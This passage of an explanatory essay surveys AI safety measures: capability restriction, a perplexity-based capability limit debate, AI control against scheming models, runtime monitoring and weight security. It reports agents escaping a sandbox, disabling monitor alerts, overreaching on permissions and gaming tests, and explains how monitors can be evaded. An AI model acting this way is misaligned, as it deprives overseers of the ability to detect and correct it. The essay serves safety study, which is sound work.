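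The other assumption is that nobody will supply the missing knowledge from outside. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An agent with a search tool might find such a passage itself. A safeguard added after training, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped against supplied passages, but no combination they tested withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. They observe that a person could search for easily found information without the model. I accept this for simple facts, but a model that can explain a difficult paper to a novice still adds something that a search does not. A company can use containment to make up for this weakness in filtering, by keeping the filtered agent off the web.

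Some abilities are also too useful to remove. The payroll agent has to read and change code, and much of the knowledge it needs to repair flaws would also help someone exploit them. Removing knowledge of virology sacrifices less because most users never need it. Removing dangerous abilities also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting last year's tax records by mistake, since it would do so with an ability it was meant to have.

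### Keeping a model back

The remaining form of capability restriction applies to the whole model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. Withholding a release is an unusual form of capability restriction because it doesn't change the weights, so a thief who copied them would have all the model's abilities. It restricts only who can use those abilities, and it works only if the weights stay secure. Not training the model in the first place avoids the risk of theft.

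Anthropic meant the decision to be temporary and expected wider release of models at that level to become appropriate as defenders strengthened critical systems and safeguards matured. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A later version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. The benefit of the delay depends on how much defenders repaired in the meantime.

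The same post criticises Anthropic's more recent decision to postpone pretraining of its next model from November to January while it improved its security and alignment work. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. The complaint applies to any company's unilateral promise not to build something, which is one reason to want a measure that several companies share.

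### A common limit on how capable models may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

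Their suggested yardstick, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

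OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On the company's own test data, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70 but does not know what they will be. He values perplexity because it may register progress towards abilities that nobody has thought to test.

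There may be little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's figure has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Pachocki wants developers to stop at the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. But *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) notes that the plan does not specify the milestone or who would verify it.

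Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks.

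OpenAI's models show the problem with using loss to limit capability. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A limit between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", which a capability ceiling would need.

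Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods.

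The two sides disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains made outside pretraining, and OpenAI proposed using it together with other evaluations. Kaplan would rather rely on a capability index measured after all training is complete, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. These methods would have caught o3 but might miss an ability that nobody knew to test for, which was why Pachocki wanted to use perplexity.

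## AI control: using a model on the assumption that it is hostile

In AI control, researchers plan for a model that may already be misaligned. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a short statement by the group that introduced the approach, calls an AI controlled if it could not cause damage even if it were egregiously misaligned. Direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring are central to this work, and Kaplan would rather use such tests, among other measures, than perplexity. Some older writing used "AI control" for the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, which most researchers now call alignment.

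The adversary that these researchers chiefly have in mind is a scheming model, one that hides its aims and acts to improve its chances of eventually seizing power. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from 2024, describes two lines of defence against it. Alignment tries to ensure that the model isn't scheming, and control tries to ensure that a scheming model couldn't get past the safeguards. A catastrophe requires both to fail:

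P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model is scheming) × P(the safeguards fail, given that it is)

If a company thought there was a 10% chance that its model was scheming, and a 20% chance that a scheming model would succeed, it would put the risk of successful scheming at 2%. Alignment research is meant to lower the first probability, and control research is meant to lower the second.

### Testing ability instead of motive

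The main argument for control is that the second probability is easier to estimate. If the payroll agent behaves perfectly for a month, it may be aligned, or it may be hostile and waiting for a better opportunity. Redwood Research argues that any good behaviour a tester observes could be an act, and that existing methods cannot rule this out.

A model's abilities are easier to investigate than its goals. In a control evaluation, testers instruct or train the model to attack, then measure how often the safeguards stop it. They don't need to know its actual goals. Companies with serious security treat their staff in a similar way. They can't be sure that no employee is compromised, so they try to limit the damage a few compromised employees could do.

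Redwood Research regards ordinary tests for dangerous abilities as a special case of control evaluations with no safeguards. If a model can't do anything dangerous in such a test, nothing more is needed, but control becomes important once it can. The payroll agent needs to be able to change code, but the company can test whether the agent could use that ability for sabotage without anyone noticing.

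A failed attack is reassuring only if the testers are at least as good at devising attacks as the model would be, and if the model isn't hiding its abilities during the test. Redwood Research thinks testers have advantages for now. They can spend months on an attack and learn from each failure, whereas a model caught in real use may not get a second chance. Redwood still recommends a large allowance for error. If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the true figure would probably be more like 5% to 20%. Testing for control is therefore easier than testing for good motives, but about as hard as testing security against human attackers.

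Developers typically run control evaluations in settings built for the purpose, where the model can carry out its attacks, according to *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026). The results are only indirect evidence about a real workplace, because the opportunities for harm there may depend on its own code, services and tasks. Olmo and colleagues propose testing under conditions closer to real use.

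### The same sandbox under two assumptions

*ControlConf 2026* (2026), a conference report by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes two senses in which people use "AI control": an approach to assessing risk, and a class of techniques that might pass the assessment. The payroll company could use the approach to assess the risk of its whole arrangement, and the techniques are measures it could install.

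*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for protecting itself against its own agents. It suggests 15 measures, including automated monitoring, access control and the means to shut agents down, and lists sandboxing as a way to prevent harm. Few of these measures are unique to control, and many come from established security practice.

Whether the payroll agent's sandbox is part of a control scheme depends on how the company tests it, even if the software is the same. If the company is using the sandbox for containment alone, it might give the agent a thousand ordinary repairs on copied data and check that it never touched last year's tax records. In a control scheme, the company would tell a copy of the agent to get at the records by any means it could find. A thousand uneventful repairs show that accidents are rare, but they show very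 little about sabotage, since a hostile agent could do ordinary repairs properly.

A control evaluation also has to cover harm that the sandbox permits. If the agent hides a flaw in the payroll code, it hasn't crossed any boundary, because changing the code is its job. The result then depends on the code review and the monitoring, so the arrangement can fail even if the sandbox is excellent. An arrangement with a mediocre sandbox can also pass if something else stops the agent in time.

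Phuong and colleagues assume that all copies of an untrusted model share one hostile goal and do their best to cooperate. Under that assumption, if copies of the payroll agent's model also maintained the payroll company's network and reviewed its code, the company would have to examine those copies as well as the payroll agent. They don't expect models to be this hostile or this well coordinated, but would rather overestimate the danger than underestimate it. One reason for this caution is the number of possible attackers. They estimate that fewer than 0.1% of a company's employees are insider threats, whereas nearly all of its agents could be if one widely used model were misaligned.

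### Who is trusted, and what counts as failure

Google DeepMind's plan treats all human employees, and all AI models below a certain level of ability, as trusted. This assumption applies only to AI control. A dishonest employee is still a danger to the company, but other security measures have to deal with that danger.

Shlegeris (2023), in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, argued that the only reliable way to rule out scheming was to show that a model was too weak to scheme. The more capable a model is, the less confident a developer can be that it is not scheming. The developer therefore has capable models that it cannot trust, weaker models that it can, and trusted people, whose labour is expensive. It has to use the weaker models and the people to keep the capable models from causing trouble.

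A model can be perfectly aligned and still be called "untrusted", because nobody can show that it is aligned. A trusted model may still be mistaken or fooled.

Even this limited trust depends on how models reason. Shlegeris's test assumed that a model would have to plan its deception within the computation that produces a single piece of text. A commenter replied that later models might spread their planning over many such steps, and Shlegeris agreed that the argument required models to have nowhere to keep secret notes.

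Control fails if a hostile model could cause serious harm before anyone stopped it, even if no model has tried and no incident has occurred. If the payroll company's agent deleted the only copy of the tax records by mistake, that would be an accident, but it would also show that a hostile agent could have done the same.

If the company instead catches the agent attempting sabotage, alignment has failed but control has succeeded. Redwood Research counts catching a model in the act as a win because people would then have clear evidence of serious misalignment and would be much more likely to shut the model down until they had a credible solution.

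### A safeguard for a limited period

Trusting a model because it is weak becomes less useful as the best models improve. In the talk *AI Control*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind predicted that the gap between the best trusted model and the models developers want to use would keep growing until the trusted model was of little use (Phuong, 2025). *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) identifies superhuman strategies as the central challenge in blocking an AI's routes to power. Such strategies also limit testing, because a human team cannot test against a strategy it could never have thought of. Phuong and colleagues expect control to become infeasible for a vastly superintelligent AI.

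The case for AI control therefore applies to a limited period. Redwood Research expects developers to build models that would be very dangerous without safeguards, but useful enough to reduce the risk from later models, before they build any that are too capable to control. The controlled models could speed up alignment research. The plan achieves little if that period is very short, or if competition makes developers rush through it.

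Redwood Research uses a hypothetical calculation to show why it might be acceptable to wait before using a more powerful AI. Suppose the necessary safety research would take 30 years without AI, and setting up the safeguards takes three months. With an AI that speeds up research 30 times, the whole job takes a year and three months. An AI that speeds it up 3,000 times cuts the research to a few days, but the setup still takes three months. The much more dangerous AI therefore saves only about a year. This argument would persuade only a developer that didn't expect a rival to use that year.

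Phuong also warned that control might encourage developers to use models they knew to be misaligned, because they felt protected, although control does nothing about the cause of the misalignment. Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a journalist's account of the 2026 control conference, describes a dark assumption behind the field, that companies will deploy ever more capable models whether or not they are aligned. Phuong still thought control was probably the most effective way to reduce the risk in the near term, because it offers much stronger assurance than attempts to test alignment.

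### The field in April 2026

The conference, ControlConf, brought 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to Berkeley for two days. A year earlier, according to *ControlConf 2026*, control had consisted mostly of scattered papers, blog posts and a few dedicated teams. By April 2026, AI companies had begun to use it:

- OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents, and reported various kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming.
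- Anthropic had given Claude Code a mode in which a model, instead of the user, decides whether to permit each action.
- Anthropic and Meta had published tests of whether an agent could complete a hidden task without the monitor flagging it.
- David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security in order to test it.

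*Announcing ControlConf 2026* said that the safety of real agents would soon depend on control techniques. Yet nearly all the main speakers at the conference agreed that most of the risk still lay in the future. Several talks used a forecast that gave superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving by mid-2029. Speakers also doubted that today's methods would last, because some rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which later models may not provide. The opening talk raised the possibility that the field lacks companies willing to give up some capability for safety more than it lacks techniques.

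### When the model is not scheming

If OpenAI's monitors had found misbehaviour but no scheming, a critic might ask why anyone should design safeguards against a schemer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by Alex Mallen, argues that present misalignment increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", in which a model mainly wants to do well in training and evaluations. A fitness-seeking payroll agent might alter the overtime test to make it pass and leave the calculation wrong. It need not have a plan beyond the task or share a goal with its other copies. The evidence since April also supports this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in a July incident had mostly been trying to cheat on a test and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

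Mallen replies that control is designed for the worst case, so it also protects against less dangerous motives. A model's motives may also change. One copy might acquire a more ambitious goal during its work and pass it on to others through shared notes or memory, so a company shouldn't rely on the motives it saw at the start.

Mallen acknowledges that the reply has limits. Control doesn't improve sloppy work, which may be the main near-term danger from fitness-seeking models, particularly in safety research, where it is hard to tell good work from work that only looks good. Control also becomes unreliable at the levels of ability where such models would be most likely to seize power.

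A test against a stealthy agent also does not necessarily cover a careless one. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) simulated a service that handles disputed payments, with three scripted agents. The careless agent caused serious failures in 6.82% of cases, the stealthy one in 4.47% and the honest one in 0.98%. A worst-case adversary could imitate carelessness whenever that helped it, but the adversary in a company's test may not be that thorough.

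### When the company does not own the model

Lim built the simulation to study a different objection, that many organisations lack the access that AI control depends on. The payroll company owns its model and can inspect everything, but a company that rents a model over the internet may have incomplete logs and no view of the model's internal reasoning. The vendor may also replace the model without notice, and an earlier control evaluation would not apply to the new one. Lim gives the example of a national payments operator that must answer to a regulator for decisions made with a model that a foreign vendor controls.

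The simulation covered 1.35 million invented cases and 20 combinations of access. The most important access was a checkpoint where the operator could hold an action before it took effect. With a checkpoint, interventions succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% without one, and the average rate of serious failure fell from 5.53% to 3.13%. The operator could explain 83% of failures afterwards when the vendor gave notice of changes to the model, but only about 5% when the vendor could change it without notice. Restricting the agent's tools cut serious failures from 4.48% to 0.60%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed successfully from about 85% to 60%. Lim used no real payment data or language models, so these figures illustrate how access matters but don't estimate failure rates at any real institution.

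Lim concludes that partial control is possible if the operator has complete logs and its own checkpoint, but that there is a limit to how much control it can achieve. The limit is lowest for deceptive failures, which control researchers worry about most, because detecting them may require access to the model's internals. This is a weaker objection to Google DeepMind's plan, which concerns a developer's use of its own models inside its own systems, than to the assumption that the developer's customers get the same protection. If the payroll company switched to a rented model, it could still log the agent's actions, restrict its tools and hold risky changes for approval, but it would also have to trust the vendor.

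## Runtime monitoring: watching what a system does and stepping in

The main argument for runtime monitoring is that a useful agent needs wide access, and some of the harm it could do with that access looks like ordinary work until someone examines it. No boundary can let an agent repair payroll code while preventing it from adding a hidden flaw, so someone has to look at the change itself. The argument grows stronger as companies give agents more to do.

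Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two cases from inside the company. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. In the other, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode, the setting in which a model approves or refuses actions in place of the user, blocked both. A fixed rule could have blocked them too, but it would also have stopped people who had a good reason to assign that role or use that site.

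After its models got out of a sandbox in July 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, inside and outside the company.

### From the record to the repair

Watching an agent does not by itself prevent harm. A person or program has to record what the agent does, judge whether it is harmful, raise an alert, decide on a response, stop the agent and repair the damage. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

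According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models under a setting that turned off both blocking and logging. The system kept no record of any exchanges it flagged, and no reviewer saw the flags. Anyone looking for those exchanges later had to search the raw transcripts.

A company may also leave some of its work unmonitored. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the tests where the July incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its current monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the real incident, the agents broke into another company's systems more than 30 hours after that point. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the monitors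 needed to detect.

A monitor can misjudge a record even when the record is complete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses the company examined, the automatic reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change and the agent overwrites shared history to do so, the reviewer might treat the request as permission, even though the user never mentioned the history.

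An alert may never arrive if the monitored system can tamper with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitor and turned off its alerts while working on two coding tasks. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company had no satisfying explanation.

A system may keep running for hours after a monitor raises an alert. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento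 con sus modelos*.

A monitor that cannot stop the system it watches can only detect problems. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, describes a service that can block the rest of a conversation for certain kinds of request. For other kinds, it can only send an alert, and the developer needs another way to act on it. The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of checking each action in advance, so an action may be over before the monitor flags it. OpenAI warns that "a stopped request does not undo earlier actions".

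Only some of an agent's actions can be undone. The payroll company could restore last year's tax records from a backup, but it couldn't recall a salary list that the agent had sent to a stranger.

### Preventing an action or reviewing it afterwards

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish "control" from "oversight", which helps to sort monitors. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's work to prevent a failure. "Oversight" happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it finds failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Their "control" is much broader than AI control, since it includes measures for systems that nobody suspects of being hostile, such as the fixed limits on a car's fuel injector. They class red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, as oversight,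 although it is central to AI control.

A monitor that checks each action and can refuse it counts as AI control. Examples include auto mode and a classifier that Anthropic built for its security tests in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

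Reviewing logs after an agent has finished is oversight. Companies call this monitoring too, but by then nobody can step in. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for tests in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's monitor for these agents also reviewed sessions after they had ended.

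Some arrangements both review past actions and prevent later ones. When OpenAI's developer service flags an action that has already happened and blocks the conversation, it prevents whatever the agent would have done next. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection, which alerts people to unusual behaviour, as oversight even when its purpose is prevention. The person who gets the alert still needs a control to intervene with.

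Reviewing logs is worth doing even though it happens after the system has acted. In August 2026, Anthropic scanned transcripts that an earlier search had missed, found an incident from January, and notified those affected. But logs do not always show harm. Anthropic points out that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send data through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

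Prevention also has limits, because it requires judging an action before it happens. Manheim and Homewood note that some systems act too fast for a person to keep up, and that in other cases nobody understands the action well enough to judge it. They give the example of changes to complex code, whose effects even its maintainers often miss.

### People and programs as reviewers

The simplest way to block harmful actions is to ask the user for permission first. Claude Code originally did this for each risky step, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are probably harmless, and users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposed.

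An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but it is harder to explain the decline within a session that way.

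Anthropic had earlier reported that the automatic reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This figure came from only 52 real cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, was much less favourable. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of the misses were edits to files inside the project, which Anthropic had exempted from review because users can inspect and reverse them later. Among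 the actions that did reach the reviewer, it still missed 70% of those it should have blocked.

The two sets of results are compatible because the independent test deliberately used ambiguous cases. But the 83% figure describes one set of actions and should not be taken as the monitor's general performance. In attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

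### A thousand false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches 83% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag about eight harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

real alerts = 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8

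false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need about 84 hours of work a day, or ten to eleven full-time reviewers. Catching every harmful action would add only two real alerts a day. To make half of the alerts real, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 120,000 harmless actions.

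Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may start dismissing alerts out of habit. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its reviewers had dismissed correct alerts as false positives. The alerts were about faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, rather than an agent's live actions. Because of these dismissals, some environments where a model could learn to cheat stayed in use longer than they should have.

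The arithmetic explains only part of this mistake. During a review in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments and reinstated them only after fixing them, so real faults were far more common than in the example. Anthropic also reports producing environments faster than it could check them. A heavy workload can apparently lead people to dismiss good alerts even when such alerts are not rare. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make flags more precise.

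Sending most false alarms back to the agent can reduce reviewers' work. When auto mode refuses an action, Claude is instructed to look for a safer way, so a mistaken refusal usually leads to just one more attempt. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. However, this also gives a hostile agent several chances to get past the monitor.

Another way is to run further automatic checks before a suspicious case reaches a person. In OpenAI's version, described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple detectors first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model reads the recent conversation behind anything they flag, and an investigating agent then reconstructs the cases that still look suspicious. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the detectors cleared, in case they missed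 something. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

Extra checks can discard real alerts. The first stage of auto mode's reviewer wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a more careful second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

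### Trusting the monitor, the records and the people

Relying on monitoring means trusting the monitor. Auto mode began with one Claude model reviewing another's actions. If copies of a model might cooperate, as Phuong and colleagues assume, a company cannot rely on a copy of the agent's model to review the agent. Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes. When it introduced auto mode, it reported that it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice.

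To keep an agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The reviewer therefore cannot always tell, for example, whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. OpenAI's monitors do read the model's reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Each method can catch problems that the other misses. The reviewer may block an action even if the model hides its reasons for it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may detect a problem when the model's actions look harmless.

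A model trained with rewards might learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified its classifier for use in training so that it would not encourage this.

The agent must not be able to alter its records or the settings that determine who gets an alert. If the payroll agent could edit its own log, a complete-looking log would be poor evidence of what it had done. The agents that turned off OpenAI's alerts showed why the settings need the same protection.

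Someone has to answer the alerts, and that person needs both the knowledge to judge them and the power to act. Manheim and Homewood observe that a second reviewer can make up for inattention but not for a lack of understanding. A payroll clerk might notice a strange message to an outside address, but ten clerks might all approve flawed code. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Watching and interrupting may be a better use of an expert's attention than approving each action, but it depends on the expert noticing problems in time.

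### What a sealed machine hides

Containment and monitoring can interfere with each other. Many companies run programs on every computer to look for signs of intrusion. When companies were considering Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why these programs couldn't inspect what happened inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the programs out, so they could detect only that it was running.

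To address this, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is "not the same as live monitoring". The customer's security team wanted control, but the seal leaves it with what Manheim and Homewood call oversight. This matters most to companies that have to show they can monitor their computers.

A monitor inside the sealed machine can observe more than one outside, but it is more exposed to the agent, which might disable it after taking over the machine. Anthropic places some of its checks at the openings, where separate programs enforce rules on the agent's requests and can inspect the responses. These checks work well for catching a leaked salary list, which has to pass through an opening, but less well for catching a flaw in code that stays inside.

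A boundary can also make monitoring easier. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because Claude could work freely inside the sandbox. Users who see fewer requests may pay more attention to each one.

### OpenAI's halt system

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

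Every research job sends its identification number with each request for output from a model. The software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a person or a monitor orders a halt, there is a delay before Control Room refuses all further requests from that job, whichever model it uses. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to temporary storage of earlier answers to these checks, which the system needs to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, all requests fail too, so the models stop instead of running unsupervised.

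Researchers constantly change the code of their own experiments, so OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models, where a faulty experiment cannot easily bypass it. The system covers research, and OpenAI has separate means of shutting down the models that serve its customers.

Control Room addresses the stopping step that failed in September, but the 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job. OpenAI's procedure, as described in August, aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a real problem before they were expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, a job could run for an hour before the halt order. A monitor can order some halts without waiting for a person. Even then, the payroll agent would need only a moment to send the salary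 list, so the company would have to check the message before it was sent.

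## Weight security: keeping the model from being copied

A halt order stops only the machines that check for it, so it may not stop a stolen copy of the payroll agent's model. The company's other safeguards don't cover the copy either, and the company cannot recall it.

An incident from April 2026 shows the difference between having access to a model and having a copy of its weights. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them send requests to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own report. They could use Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, but it could not have cut off their access if they had copied the weights.

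Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND concluded that the thief needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights themselves may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

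Removing a stolen model's refusal training is cheap. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, described doing it to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Jeffrey also pointed out that plans for AI control depend on a cautious developer, and people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be cautious with it.

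The case for weight security is strongest for a model that is clearly more capable than any publicly available one. In rud.is's opinion, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 would add little to what anyone can already do.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, identified 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, and defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Most discussions of weight security now use this scale.

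| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; logs of sensitive access; outside testing |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
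| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output rate built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each RAND security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it. RAND does not prescribe a level for any particular model. Anthropic's similar-sounding AI Safety Levels (ASLs) do set out the safeguards that a model of a given capability needs. ASL-3 and SL3 are therefore different things, although they are meant to stop some of the same people.

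The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also warned that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so an attacker could steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server, however well the main copy was protected.

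### Few copies, few people, locked machines

Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. They can send it questions or run approved experiments through software that doesn't give them the file. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have direct access. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, while others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, researchers still sometimes keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

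In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic lists ten controls. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Staff computers run only software the company has approved in advance, and only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold weights. Employees prove their identity with a physical key, and those with privileged cloud accounts have to do so again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's own computer.

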